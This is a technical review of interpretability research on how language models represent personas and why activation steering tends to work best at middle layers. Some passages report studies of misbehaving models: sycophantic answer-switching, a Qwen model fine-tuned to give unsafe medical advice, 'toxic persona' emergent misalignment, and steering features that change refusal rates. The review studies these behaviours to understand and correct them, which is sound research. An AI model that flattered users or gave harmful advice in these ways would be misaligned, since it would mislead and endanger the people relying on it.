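The MLPs in layers 1 to 3 and attention in layers 9 to 11 (depths of 0.56 to 0.69) had consistently larger effects across the ten pairs. To find out at which tokens the early MLPs matter, Poonia and Jain patched them only at the identity word. In the first MLP layer, this had nearly the same effect as patching every token, but in later layers the effect quickly faded to almost nothing. The MLPs in the next layers must therefore contribute mostly at other tokens, presumably ones to which attention has already copied some of the information.

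In another test, Poonia and Jain measured each MLP's direct effect on the answer. They left the second run unchanged until the final sum, just before the last normalization, and swapped one MLP's output there. Only MLPs near the end of the network had any direct effect, so the early MLPs influence the answer only through later layers.

The attention of some middle heads depends on the output of early MLPs. Poonia and Jain identified twelve heads with large effects, five of which consistently attended more to racial identity words than to other words. When the researchers replaced the MLP output from a racial or colour prompt with the output from a compliment or insult prompt, those heads attended much less to the identity word. For most heads, only the first MLP layer mattered. These results don't show what the heads pass on to later tokens.

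### Near-ties on multiple-choice questions

The persona words barely changed how well the model did. Insults lowered the probability of the correct letter by an average of 0.27 percentage points compared with compliments. Only 71 to 300 of the roughly 14,000 questions were usable for each pair of prompts.

The questions that the model answered correctly under only one persona were probably close calls. It answered 272 questions correctly only as a "good" student and 245 only as a "bad" one. For "good" and "sharp", the counts were 71 and 72. If the persona words strongly and consistently influenced reasoning, the counts would be much less even.

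The experiment therefore shows how the effect of changing one word reaches the answer letter, and this may have little to do with character. Changing a word unrelated to any persona might produce a similar map, but Poonia and Jain did not run that control. They repeated the layer-level patching in two other small models. Llama 3.2 3B gave similar results, while Qwen2.5 1.5B also showed large effects in the 18th MLP layer and the first attention layer, which they could not explain. None of the three models had to maintain a manner of speaking over a whole response.

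### A sharp turn in the persona direction

Izawa and colleagues studied longer responses. They computed persona directions for their six traits at the input and output of every attention and MLP sublayer, as well as in the residual stream. The output vectors show what each sublayer adds before it mixes with what is already in the stream.

Cosine similarity between layers shows that the persona direction in the residual stream changes gradually through the early layers, turns sharply at one attention layer, and then stays nearly constant to the last layer. The turn occurs at layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B (a depth of 0.71) and layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B (0.44). The common default layers for steering are 20 in Qwen, where the turn occurs, and 16 in Llama, two layers after it.

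A sharp turn in the persona direction means that a layer has added something large compared with what was there before. Suppose the direction entering a layer is (3, 0) and attention adds a difference of (0, 4). The new direction is (3, 4), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 to the old one. If a later layer adds a perpendicular difference of length 1, the result has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to (3, 4), because that direction is already 5 units long. Later layers may therefore still add information about the persona while the direction stays stable, if their contributions are comparatively small or point the same way.

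The turn could also reflect a general change in how the network represents text at that depth. To check, Izawa and colleagues averaged activity over responses to 1,000 ordinary questions. In Llama, these averages did not change sharply at layer 14. In Qwen, they showed a weaker version of the persona pattern, so part of the turn there may not be specific to personas.

### The head contribution score

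An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so Izawa and colleagues could split the persona vector at layers 20 and 14 into one part per head. Write oᵢ for the output of head i, Wᵢ for the matrix that converts it into a residual stream vector, and f for the difference in means. The head's score is

sᵢ = (f(oᵢ)Wᵢ) · f(attention output)

The score is high if a head's persona difference is long and points the same way as the whole layer's. Suppose three heads contribute (3, 1), (2, 1) and (−1, 0). The layer's persona vector is their sum, (4, 2), and the scores are 14, 10 and −4. The scores add up to 20, the squared length of (4, 2), as they always do when the layer's vector is the sum of the heads' vectors. A head's score divided by this total is its share of the layer's persona vector, and a negative score means that the head's difference points partly in the opposite direction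 to that vector.

In Qwen, heads 3, 5 and 28 of layer 20 had the highest scores for every trait the researchers evaluated at that layer, and in Llama, heads 24, 30 and 32 of layer 14 did. Izawa and colleagues call these Style Modulation Heads. For hallucination in Qwen, steering worked best at layer 19 and with different heads. The Llama head numbers need checking before reuse, because the paper's labels include both 0 and 32, and a Llama layer has only 32 heads.

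Izawa and colleagues then strengthened one head at a time while the model followed a neutral prompt. Strengthening any of the selected heads raised trait scores, but the most effective head differed between traits. Heads whose own scores were higher tended to have stronger effects, which was not guaranteed, because a head's score measures only what the head writes.

### Removing the heads

In the opposite test, Izawa and colleagues gave Qwen prompts that induce a persona and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero at both prompt and response tokens. They removed heads from layer 20 first, then layer 15, then layer 19, and trait scores fell sharply. Removing random heads caused no such drop, and removing high-scoring heads from layers 24 and 18, where steering had little effect, made almost no difference. Coherence and MMLU accuracy remained stable. A comparable test in Llama gave similar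 results.

The ablation is good evidence that the model needs these heads to express a persona it has been told to adopt. It also counts against a strict reading of the paper's claim that three heads govern personas independently, because the researchers also removed heads from two more layers. They chose layers 15 and 19 because strengthening attention there had also raised trait scores. Layer 20 may have the largest role in Qwen, but other layers may contribute too.

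Even if the model needs the heads in layer 20, they might only copy a persona representation that earlier layers built at the tokens of the system prompt and the text generated so far. Removing the heads would have the same effect whether they copy the persona or work it out, and Izawa and colleagues did not measure which tokens the heads attend to.

### Do components that write more win by default?

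Izawa and colleagues also steered at the output of each attention and MLP component, one at a time. The effect was large only at the attention layers where the direction turns. But they multiplied each component's own persona vector by 2.5, so components with larger vectors received a larger push, just as layers with larger raw differences do in an ordinary steering sweep.

This is a flaw if the goal is to find where a steering vector of a given size works best, and repeating the layer sweep with vectors of equal length would help with that. The existing sweep is evidence only about which component writes the persona, and for that question it makes sense to count how much each one writes.

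The scaling is less of a problem for the choice of heads. Izawa and colleagues repeated the ranking with cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on vector length, and the same heads ranked highest, although by a smaller margin. The scaling doesn't affect the ablation, because the ablation doesn't multiply anything.

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied one kind of sycophancy, in which the model answers correctly and then changes its answer because the user doubts it. They trained probes on the residual stream, the MLP outputs and each attention head, and steered with the probe weights. To compare these parts of the network, they used directions of equal length, although their formula keeps a separate scale factor for the activity. The table shows the percentage of the model's answers that were correct after the user's challenge.

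| What they changed | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.6 | 37.2 |
| Attention heads | 53.6 | 49.3 |
| Residual stream | 46.9 | 39.0 |
| MLP output | 39.6 | 39.8 |
| MLP output, random direction | 45.1 | 42.0 |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 48.1 | 48.2 |

Steering attention heads worked best in both models, so the heads' advantage doesn't depend on longer vectors. Steering the MLPs worked worse than steering in a random direction, although the MLP probes had reached 97.3 percent accuracy in Gemma. The comparison may still favor the heads, because Genadi and colleagues searched over both the number of heads and the steering strength, and the selected heads could come from several layers, while they steered the residual stream at single layers.

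The influential attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, gave unusually high weight to the user's expression of doubt. In this kind of sycophancy, the heads seem to contribute at least partly by bringing in information from the user's message.

### Five ways to steer at one layer

Izawa and colleagues tested whether steering through the heads keeps text more coherent than steering the residual stream. They compared five conditions at the layer they had identified in each model. Two used the persona direction of the whole stream, one after the MLP and one after attention. The other three used persona vectors from the whole attention output, from the three selected heads, and from those three heads plus two that work against them.

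They tested six traits in each model, once by adding the trait under a neutral prompt and once by subtracting it under a prompt that induces it. The score averages the best trait result at each level of coherence, from 80 up to the highest level that all five conditions reached. A higher score is better in both tests.

The three heads scored best in 11 of 12 cases in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. These are the scores for three of the cases in which the researchers added a trait:

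| Vector | Humour, Qwen | Defeatism ("loser"), Llama | Hallucination, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream after the MLP | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 |
| Stream after attention | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 |
| Three heads | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 |
| Three heads and two opposing heads | 41.1 | 43.3 | 25.9 |

The heads' advantage varied a lot. For humour in Qwen, they scored twice as high as the stream after attention. For defeatism in Llama, they were only 3.2 points ahead of the whole attention output. The heads did worse in three cases in Llama, when the researchers tried to strengthen evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They worked better for subtracting traits. When the researchers subtracted sycophancy in Llama, the heads scored 91.5, compared with 65.2 for the stream after attention.

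Differences in vector length are not a problem here, because Izawa and colleagues tried strengths from 0.5 to at least 10 in every condition and kept increasing the strength until the trait score peaked. The choice of layer could still matter, because they used the layer where steering the attention output worked best, which in Llama is 14 rather than the usual 16. Steering the residual stream might have worked better at a different layer.

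The comparison also has less to do with location than it seems. If a researcher adds αf(oᵢ) to the output of head i, the layer multiplies it by Wᵢ and adds it to the stream:

attention output → attention output + αf(oᵢ)Wᵢ

Adding αf(oᵢ)Wᵢ to the stream just after attention gives exactly the same result. Four of the five conditions therefore change the network at the same point and differ only in the vector they add. The stream direction contains every difference accumulated over the layers below, including differences in topic and vocabulary, while the heads' vector contains only what three heads write. The success of steering the heads shows that this narrower vector does less damage, which agrees with Izawa and colleagues' explanation that the full direction contains unrelated noise. A researcher can therefore get the same benefit from ordinary residual stream steering by using the heads'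 vector.

A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, assigned the coherence scores. Three human annotators agreed with it in 91.7 percent of comparisons, but each comparison paired a response scoring above 80 with one scoring between 10 and 30, so the check can't confirm that the judge correctly ranks responses of similar coherence.

Steering can reduce MMLU accuracy and instruction following as well as coherence. When used to strengthen harmful traits, steering the residual stream sometimes reduced accuracy and instruction following less than steering the heads did. Steering the heads did better on these two measures when used to suppress traits or strengthen harmless ones.

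### Several layers in larger models

Izawa and colleagues found no single dominant layer in two larger models, each with 48 layers. In Gemma-3-12B, strengthening the attention output raised trait scores at layers 18, 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 (relative depths of 0.38 to 0.58). The persona direction turned sharply several times, at layers that depended on the trait. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same change worked at layers 27, 32 and 39 (0.56 to 0.81), and the most effective layer depended on the trait. The persona direction never turned sharply in this model.

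Both models still had a few heads with high contribution scores, but in Qwen3-30B-A3B the scores only partly predicted which heads would steer the model well.

Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models have room to spread a function across more layers. That may be right, but the two larger models also differ from the smaller ones in design. Gemma 3 normalizes both the input and the output of each attention and MLP block, and mixes two kinds of attention. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP weights. Testing small and large models of the same design would show whether size is responsible.

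### From shared features to specific ones

Danilov and colleagues took a different approach and asked which features are present in the stream at several depths. Their sparse autoencoders approximate each residual stream vector as a sum of learned directions, called features:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … 

Each d is a feature, each a is the strength of that feature, and b is a fixed offset. Training adjusts the features so that a few active ones reconstruct the vector well. There are about 65,000 features per layer in the main model.

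That model, Gemma-3-4B, answered emotional messages as the default Assistant or as one of four characters: a janitor in a CD shop, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. It also wrote stories. The researchers recorded features at the boundary between the user's message and the reply, and at the words "you" and "I".

They filtered the features from 11,755–31,357 per layer to 108–225. A feature had to be active in at least 40 percent of the samples (60 percent for pronouns) and had to distinguish between speakers. At the turn boundary, it also had to survive a rewording of the prompt. Strengthening or weakening it had to change the model's responses in a consistent way, according to a judge model.

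A feature counted as present for a character if its average activity for that character was at least half its highest average across the Assistant and the four roles.

| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Features left after filtering | 108 | 225 | 196 |
| Share present for a given character | 53–58% | 35–46% | 26–35% |
| Approximate number per character | 57–63 | 79–104 | 51–69 |
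| Present for all five | 24 | 20 | 9 |

A character has about as many features at layer 22 as at layer 9, so the falling share doesn't mean that it has fewer features in later layers. These counts are approximate and follow from the two rows above them in the table. The main change is that fewer of the features are common to all the characters. At layer 17 the dog has features for childlike speech and the teacher has features for friendliness and teaching, and these become more specific by layer 22.

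Llama-3.1-8B showed the same trend with independently trained autoencoders. The share of features present for a given character fell from 42–57 percent at layer 7 to 22–42 percent at layer 23, and the number common to all five characters fell from 45 to 10.

The exact figures depend on the filters. One filter removed features that were about equally active for all speakers, so the real overlap is probably larger at every depth. The autoencoders also don't show which component wrote a feature into the residual stream.

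### Early features with broad effects

Some features at layer 9 change what kind of speaker the model writes as. Danilov and colleagues found two that separate immersed storytelling from ordinary Assistant replies, in addition to the ones that can bring back the Assistant in the middle of a role. One of the two, feature 133, was active in 4.3 percent of the Assistant samples, 45 percent of the samples for the teacher (the role closest in style to the Assistant), at least 97.5 percent of the samples for three other roles, and every story. Strengthening the feature made the writing more literary and theatrical, while weakening it produced plain Assistant speech, even from a fantasy character.

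Features at layer 22 tend to be narrower than those at layer 9. One layer 9 feature makes characters describe themselves as artificial, while a related feature at layer 22 only introduces the idea of being Gemma, a language model made by Google.

To track how an early change develops, Danilov and colleagues also strengthened and weakened each of six narrative features at layer 9, including number 133. At each later layer, they measured how far the residual stream moved along that layer's direction from the Assistant to the four roles, then subtracted the movement expected from a random feature with the same alignment. For five of the six features, the gap between strengthening and weakening generally grew until layer 20, at a depth of 0.59.

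This is causal evidence that layers between 9 and 20 respond to an early feature by pushing the stream further towards a role. It doesn't identify which heads or MLPs do so.

Danilov and colleagues steered with 50 random directions at each layer. Many changed the text consistently enough to pass the judge's test, but none brought out Assistant behaviour at any layer.

### Features close to the output

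Murugan, in *Persona Subgraphs*, reports that persona-specific features are concentrated in much later layers. The study applies sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs to eight personas in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. An attribution graph estimates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The personas shared 21.3 percent of their features on average. Each had between 620 and 1,369 signature features, mostly in layers 21 to 24 (depths of 0.81 to 0.92).

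Murugan interprets personas as high-level programs built on lower-level language processing. The late concentration could also come from vocabulary. A pirate and a banker use different words, so features that prepare particular words will differ between them even if the choice of character happened much earlier. Strengthening the signature features changed the output, but strengthening features that only promote pirate words would also change it.

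Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) uses an attribution graph to connect a persona to an answer. When Claude Haiku 3.5 is told that it is a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27, it replies "I don't know", although it answers correctly without the persona. The graph runs from "preschool student" to features for young children, then to features for role-playing as a child, and then to "I don't know". Strengthening one feature for a child speaking made the model give its age as five.

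A feature for difficult problems also contributes to the refusal. It isn't active when the prompt asks for the square root of 25, which the preschooler answers. Anthropic presents the result as preliminary, and it covers a single graph. But in that graph the network goes from a description to a kind of speaker that the prompt never names, a step missing from the one-word experiments.

*Tracing the Persona Circuit*, presented at ICML in 2026, describes a similar sequence in role-play. The network first extracts information about the character, then combines it into a stable intention, and finally expresses that intention in words. According to the paper, characters often drift back to the default assistant because the persona signal is present but too weak to overcome the default.

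### Repairing a fine-tuned model with 17 heads

An exploratory experiment tested whether a few components could undo harmful training in a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The experimenter ran this version and the original on the same prompt and copied selected component outputs from the original into the fine-tuned model. A search over 784 attention heads and 224 MLP slices selected 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19 (relative depths of 0.43 to 0.68).

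A judge model rated 3 of the fine-tuned model's 36 answers as safe, compared with 30 of the original's. Copying the 17 heads raised the number to 27. Removing a single direction, the difference between the two models' average activity, raised it only to 10. A similar search in Llama-3.1-8B raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original Llama.

The fine-tuning had changed MLP weights, but the search selected only attention heads, so the components that training changes are not necessarily the best ones to repair. However, the outputs copied from the original model already reflect everything it computed in its lower layers. The 17 heads may therefore be a convenient place to restore the original model's activity without being where the bad advice originates.

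The single direction also had a much weaker effect when added to the original model. It cut the number of safe answers from 14 to 9 out of 15, and only two answers became clearly unsafe. A random direction of the same size cut the number of safe answers to 12. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports a more concentrated mechanism in versions of GPT-4o that became broadly malicious after narrow fine-tuning, where one "toxic persona" feature had the strongest control over the behaviour. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they trained different models in different ways and the Qwen experiment used only one training run and few questions.

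The same experimenter also searched for the components behind sycophancy in a 28-layer chat model. Removing nine heads in layers 10 to 16 and three MLP slices lowered sycophantic choices from 97 to 78 percent, while the score on a control task fell three points. No single head at layer 19 changed the rate of sycophantic choices by more than three points. Sycophancy therefore looks far more spread out across components than the effect of Izawa and colleagues' three heads. The tasks may explain the difference, because those three heads seem mainly to affect style, and choosing between two given answers leaves no room for it.

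### The likely sequence and its untested links

These results suggest an order in which a network could write a persona, though some of the links are still conjecture.

| Proposed link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The first MLP builds a richer representation at the persona word | Patching at that word in Llama 3.2 1B | Tested, for one-word identities and answer letters |
| Middle attention heads use that representation | Patching the first MLP changes the heads' attention to the word | Partly tested; what the heads pass on is unknown |
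| A description activates features for a kind of speaker | One attribution graph in Claude Haiku 3.5 | Mostly conjectured |
| Early speaker features move later layers towards a role | Steering at layer 9 of Gemma-3-4B | Tested, without identifying the components |
| A few attention heads write the lasting persona direction | Removing and strengthening heads in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | Tested; several layers share the role in larger models |
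| Those heads take their information from early MLPs and speaker features | Similar order of depths in different models | Conjectured |
| Late MLPs turn the persona into words | Direct effects on answer letters in Llama 3.2 1B; late features in Gemma-2-2B | Tested for letters, conjectured for free text |

The link between the early layers and the heads that write the lasting direction is the most important one to test. A researcher could give Qwen2.5-7B a villain prompt, replace the early MLP outputs at the words describing the villain with outputs from a neutral prompt, and measure how much heads 3, 5 and 28 of layer 20 still write along the persona direction. Both runs would need the same generated words, because the heads could otherwise pick up the persona from the answer. If the heads' contribution fell to its neutral level, they would depend on what the early MLPs had written, but if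 it barely changed, information about the persona would have to reach them another way.

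## Why do middle layers usually steer best?

Middle layers probably steer best because the network has already put the persona into a form that its later layers use, and enough layers remain to turn a change into suitable words. The result may also depend on how steering is measured. The norm of the residual stream grows with depth, so the same steering vector has a different relative strength at each layer, and researchers often search the middle layers first. All four explanations can be true at once, and no experiment has completely separated them.

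### Early pushes that fade

A direction from an early layer may have little effect in later layers. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the persona direction changes sharply at the layer where a few attention heads write it, so a vector from a much earlier layer points in a different direction. Nguyen and colleagues found a pattern that fits this when they steered Llama 3 8B towards conscientiousness. Steering at early layers barely changed the model's answers, steering at layer 15 improved them, and steering at some other layers made them worse than no steering.

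Later layers might also undo the effect of steering at an early layer. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) tested this with emotions in stories. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a story one sentence at a time and asked it to rate, from 0 to 10, how happy or sad the story was so far. They trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the model's activity at the end of each sentence, then steered the model with the probes' weights.

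Bigelow and colleagues steered towards happiness at layer 8 alone, a depth of 0.25. This raised the probe's reading at that layer, but the increase disappeared within a few layers and the model's ratings did not change. Steering at layers 7 to 14 together had an effect that lasted to the output. They conclude that later layers correct for steering at a single layer.

The probe readings alone can't establish that later layers cancelled the push, because each layer's probe has its own weights. Suppose the push is (2, 0), the probe at layer 8 reads the first number, and the probe at layer 12 reads the second. The probe at layer 12 would detect no change even if every layer in between had left the push untouched. Measuring how much of the original vector remains in the residual stream would show whether later layers had cancelled it.

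Steering eight layers also adds more in total than steering one, and it extends to a depth of 0.44, where steering a single layer often works. Steering more strongly at layer 8 would test whether the total matters, and steering only at layer 14 would test whether the depth does.

The fading also depended on the vector. Difference-in-means vectors changed the ratings when Bigelow and colleagues added them at a single layer, so their result is not evidence that the effect of steering at an early layer always fades. When Danilov and colleagues steered narrative features at layer 9 of Gemma-3-4B, the effect of most features grew until layer 20.

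### Models that resist steering

A model can also use the text it writes to recover from steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models with sparse autoencoder features unrelated to the question. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while strengthening a feature for human body positions. The model began by writing about standing and sitting. Then, with the steering still active, it wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a better answer.

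Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 percent of steered responses, while the four smaller models did so in less than 1 percent. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart.

McKenzie and colleagues found clearer self-correction when they steered Llama at layer 33 of 80 than at layer 50 (depths of 0.41 and 0.63). In Gemma 2 27B, they saw more recovery at layer 22 of 46 than at layer 34. They suggest that steering earlier leaves more layers to process the change and possibly correct it. The comparison is informal, since they chose the layers partly because the effect was clearer there.

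Much of the recovery doesn't require later layers to detect the steering. McKenzie and colleagues had the unsteered model continue off-topic openings taken from steered responses. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the steered model on the same questions, so the off-topic text was enough to trigger a restart.

It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after a restart. With steering still applied, the text after a restart scored 54.5 for relevance. When the researchers supplied an equally long on-topic passage and let the steered model continue from it, the score was 30.4, and without a passage it was 8.7. Recent on-topic text therefore explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from processes inside the network. Removing 26 features associated with self-correction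 reduced restarts by a quarter, which suggests that internal processes play some part.

This is only modest evidence about how depth affects persona steering. Layer 33 is in the range where persona steering often works, and most responses there never recovered. An off-topic feature also conflicts with the question in a way that a cheerful or flattering tone does not.

The experiment also weakens the claim that a direction works only near its own layer. The features for Llama came from an autoencoder trained on layer 50, yet they pulled the model off topic when McKenzie and colleagues added them 17 layers earlier. The researchers tuned the strength of each feature to get this effect, so some features may have needed a high strength.

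### Late pushes that promote words directly

Near the end of the network, the next word is often almost settled. Researchers can follow this with the logit lens, which applies the final output step early:

logitsₗ = W · Norm(hₗ)

Here W is the output matrix, and the result is one score per token in the vocabulary. The lens can mislead at early layers because W is trained only on the final state of the stream.

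In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, emotion words entered the top 50 a few layers after the best steering layer, which fits Wang and colleagues' two-factor account.

At the last layer, if normalization changes little, adding αv changes the token scores by αWv, which is the same at every position in the text. Suppose a pirate vector promotes "Ahoy". At the start of a reply, "The" scores 14 and "Ahoy" 9. In the middle of a sentence, "of" scores 13 and "Ahoy" 8. A push that adds 4 to "Ahoy" changes neither choice, while one that adds 6 changes both, so the model opens its reply with "Ahoy" but also inserts it mid-sentence.

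Steering at a middle layer lets later layers combine the persona with the context, so they can promote "Ahoy" at the start of the reply and a different pirate word, or none, in the middle of a sentence.

Depth also matters because a push at one token can affect later tokens only through attention in the layers above it or through the sampled text. In a 28-layer network, a push after layer 14 leaves 14 layers of attention, one after layer 26 leaves two, and one after the last layer leaves none. Researchers usually steer every token, so each still receives its own push, but a push after a higher layer leaves fewer layers to combine the changes at different tokens.

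Steering a late layer may be enough for a concept that a single word can express. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) steered models towards seven concepts, such as balloon and church. When they applied one existing method to all layers of Llama 3.2 3B, a judge model found the concept in 28.7 percent of texts. Leaving out only the first and last layers reduced this to 7.5 percent, not far above the 3.5 percent without steering. In Gemma 2 2B, the same change reduced it from 54.4 to 42.9 percent. The researchers did not leave out the first and last layers separately, so either could be responsible.

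In some models, a shortage of remaining layers does not explain where steering peaks. Raj steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in four models. He first tried every layer at strengths of 1 and −1, then tested nine strengths in a window of nine layers around the best one. Layer numbers in this table start at 0.

| Model (layers) | Best layer for sycophancy | Best layers for all seven | Depth | Layers left after steering |
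|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat (32) | 12 | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 | 18–20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32) | 16 | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 | 15–19 |
| Mistral 7B (32) | 13 | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 | 16–18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (28) | 18 | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 | 8–10 |

In Qwen, eight to ten layers after the steered layer are enough for steering to work. If the same number were enough in Llama 3.1, steering should still work at layers 21 to 23, but the best layers are all earlier. Either a change needs more layers to take effect in Llama, or something else makes its later layers less suitable. The first explanation fits the difference between the two models better, because the persona direction also settles later in Qwen than in Llama.

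### Longer vectors and unequal pushes

Each layer normalizes its input, so a push works mainly by changing the direction of the residual stream's vector. A push of fixed length turns a longer vector less. In this example, the pushes are perpendicular to the stream, and the stream doubles in length every eight layers, close to the growth rate that Kumar, Prasad and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1 8B.

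| Layer | Stream length | Fixed push | Share of stream | Turn | Scaled push | Share of stream | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 27° | 2.5 | 25% | 14° |
| 16 | 20 | 5 | 25% | 14° | 5 | 25% | 14° |
| 24 | 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 7° | 10 | 25% | 14° |

If only length mattered, the fixed push would work best at the earliest layer and the scaled push would work equally well at all three, so neither would peak in the middle. Length can explain why a fixed push weakens in late layers, but steering must work poorly in early layers for some other reason.

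A difference in means usually has its own length at each layer. Raj therefore calculates a relative strength:

η = |α| · mₗ / rₗ

Here mₗ is the average length of the steering vectors at layer l, and rₗ is the average length of the stream. With α = 1, mₗ = 4 and rₗ = 20, the push is 20 percent of the stream's length. If mₗ grows faster than rₗ from the early to the middle layers, the same α gives a larger push relative to the stream in the middle layers.

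Raj also ran a test that removes this advantage. He used the same η, 0.20, at seven depths from 0.25 to 0.75, steered each behaviour in turn and measured how much the other six changed. Across 1,176 measurements in four models, the average change in the probability of the matching answer was about 0.036 near a depth of 0.42 and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths.

The vectors' relative length was the same at every depth, so it cannot have produced this peak. This is the best evidence that vector length does not fully explain the advantage of middle layers. But the test measured side effects on other behaviours rather than the intended change, and it left out the first and last quarters of the network. Averaging across models would also hide any later peak in Qwen, where the best layers for the intended behaviours are much deeper.

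The strength needed for steering can vary considerably with depth. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), which steered the language of a model's answers, difference-in-means vectors at a strength of 1 achieved a steering score above 80 percent at early layers. Later layers needed progressively more strength, and 5 worked best around layer 20, possibly because stream vectors are longer at later layers. The early-layer results also show that some properties can be steered effectively before the middle layers, though the language of an answer may be easier to set than a character.

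### When a scaled push is too strong

Scaling a push to the stream's length can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the stream's length rises from 75 to 188 between two late layers, while the distance between refusing and complying grows only from 20 to 25. A push of half the stream's length is then 37.5 at the first layer, about twice the distance between the two behaviours, and 94 at the second, almost four times the distance.

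The two stream lengths come from *Look Before You Steer*, a study of refusal by Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026). They strengthened sparse autoencoder features and looked for the smallest coefficient that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, they report an activation scale of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. The same coefficients steered about 2.5 times as strongly at layer 24, and the text became incoherent.

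In the larger Gemma-2-9B, only 2 of 75 features at layer 20 of 42 failed to reach the target at any coefficient up to 20, compared with 46 of 100 at layer 36. Khan and colleagues interpret the results from both models as a sign that steering works less well closer to the output, but the small model seems to have been steered too strongly and the large one too weakly.

It is also unclear how they scaled the pushes. Their formula adds a coefficient times the feature's direction, without the activation scale, but they explain the collapse by saying that the scale multiplies the force. If the scale is the stream's full length, a typical coefficient of 3 would add a vector three times as long as the stream, and coherent text would be surprising. If the pushes were unscaled, the longer stream would help explain the failures in the large model but not the collapse in the small one.

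The jump from 75 to 188 is also hard to reconcile with Dhor and Chen's measurements, in which the stream in Gemma-2-2B grew only 1.5-fold. The collapse is good evidence that coefficients tuned at one late layer can fail two layers later, but it only weakly supports vector length as the reason.

Results from Llama 3.1 8B suggest that the stream's growing length is not the main obstacle to steering at its later layers. The average coefficient that Khan and colleagues needed rose only from 6.1 at layer 15 to 6.7 at layer 23, while the stream's length should roughly double between those layers. If the pushes were not scaled to the stream's length and only their size relative to it mattered, the coefficient should have roughly doubled too. The comparison is rough because each layer had different features and no coefficients between 5 and 10 were tested.

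### Searches that favour the middle

Middle layers seem to steer best partly because some researchers test only those layers. Nguyen and colleagues list steering in the middle third of the network as a common rule of thumb. A researcher who follows it in a 30-layer model tests layers 11 to 20, so the best result has to come from the middle.

Later studies reuse the layers that earlier ones chose. *Steer Like the LLM*, for example, steers at layer 16 in both Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B in its persona tests for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Counting such studies as separate evidence for middle layers would overstate how often other layers have been tested.

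Testing only widely spaced layers, as Ha and colleagues did, leaves the exact peak uncertain. Averaging over prompts can also put the peak in the middle layers. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best layers vary from one input to the next. Suppose steering works best at layer 10 for one prompt, layer 16 for a second and layer 22 for a third, and that each prompt's effect is 6 at its best layer and falls by 0.5 for each layer away from it. At layer 16 the effects are 3, 6 and 3, an average of 4. At layer 10 they are 6, 3 and 0, an average of 3. Layer 16 has the highest average, although steering works better at other layers for two of the three prompts. Some of the variation between inputs may be noise, since a search over many layers for one prompt can find a high score by chance.

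These habits can't explain the whole pattern, because Raj, Panickssery and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all tried every layer and still found peaks in or near the middle. But even a full scan can test some layers more thoroughly than others. Raj tested strengths above 1 only near the layer that had done best at 1 and −1, so his search would miss a layer elsewhere that needs twice that strength.

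Evidence that doesn't depend on a steering search would help here, and Dixon and colleagues provide some. They used influence functions, which estimate how training a model slightly more on one example would change its tendency to express a concept. The estimate is a sum of contributions from each layer:

influence of an example = I₁ + I₂ + … + I_L

Each term is large if the example would change that layer's weights in a way that strengthens the concept without greatly disturbing the model's other predictions. The scores for toxicity were clearly concentrated in the middle layers, while those for objects and truthfulness were nearly the same at every layer.

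The toxicity result suggests that the middle layers matter for at least one broad concept, regardless of how researchers choose where to steer. But truthfulness is hardly simpler than toxicity, so abstraction alone doesn't easily explain why their results differ. The calculation also includes only MLP weights, while attention heads seem to write much of the lasting persona direction. Based on these scores, Dixon and colleagues propose steering the middle layers more strongly, but they have not tested this.

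### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The explanations predict different results in experiments that researchers could run with existing methods. Each test would need the same trait, prompts and judge at every layer.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The early direction has the wrong form | Add the direction from layer 20 at layer 8, with the same relative strength as layer 8's own direction | The direction from layer 20 works much better |
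| Later layers undo an early push | Keep the generated words fixed, track the push through the layers and restore whatever each layer removes | The push shrinks, and restoring it brings back the effect |
| Late pushes leave too little computation | Steer in the middle, but hold the outputs of all later layers at their unsteered values | Most of the persona disappears |
| Vector length distorts the comparison | Steer every layer at several equal relative strengths, and require the same coherence | The peak moves or flattens |
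| The search favours the middle | Try the same strengths at every layer, choose the best layer on half of the prompts and measure it on the rest | The middle loses much of its advantage |

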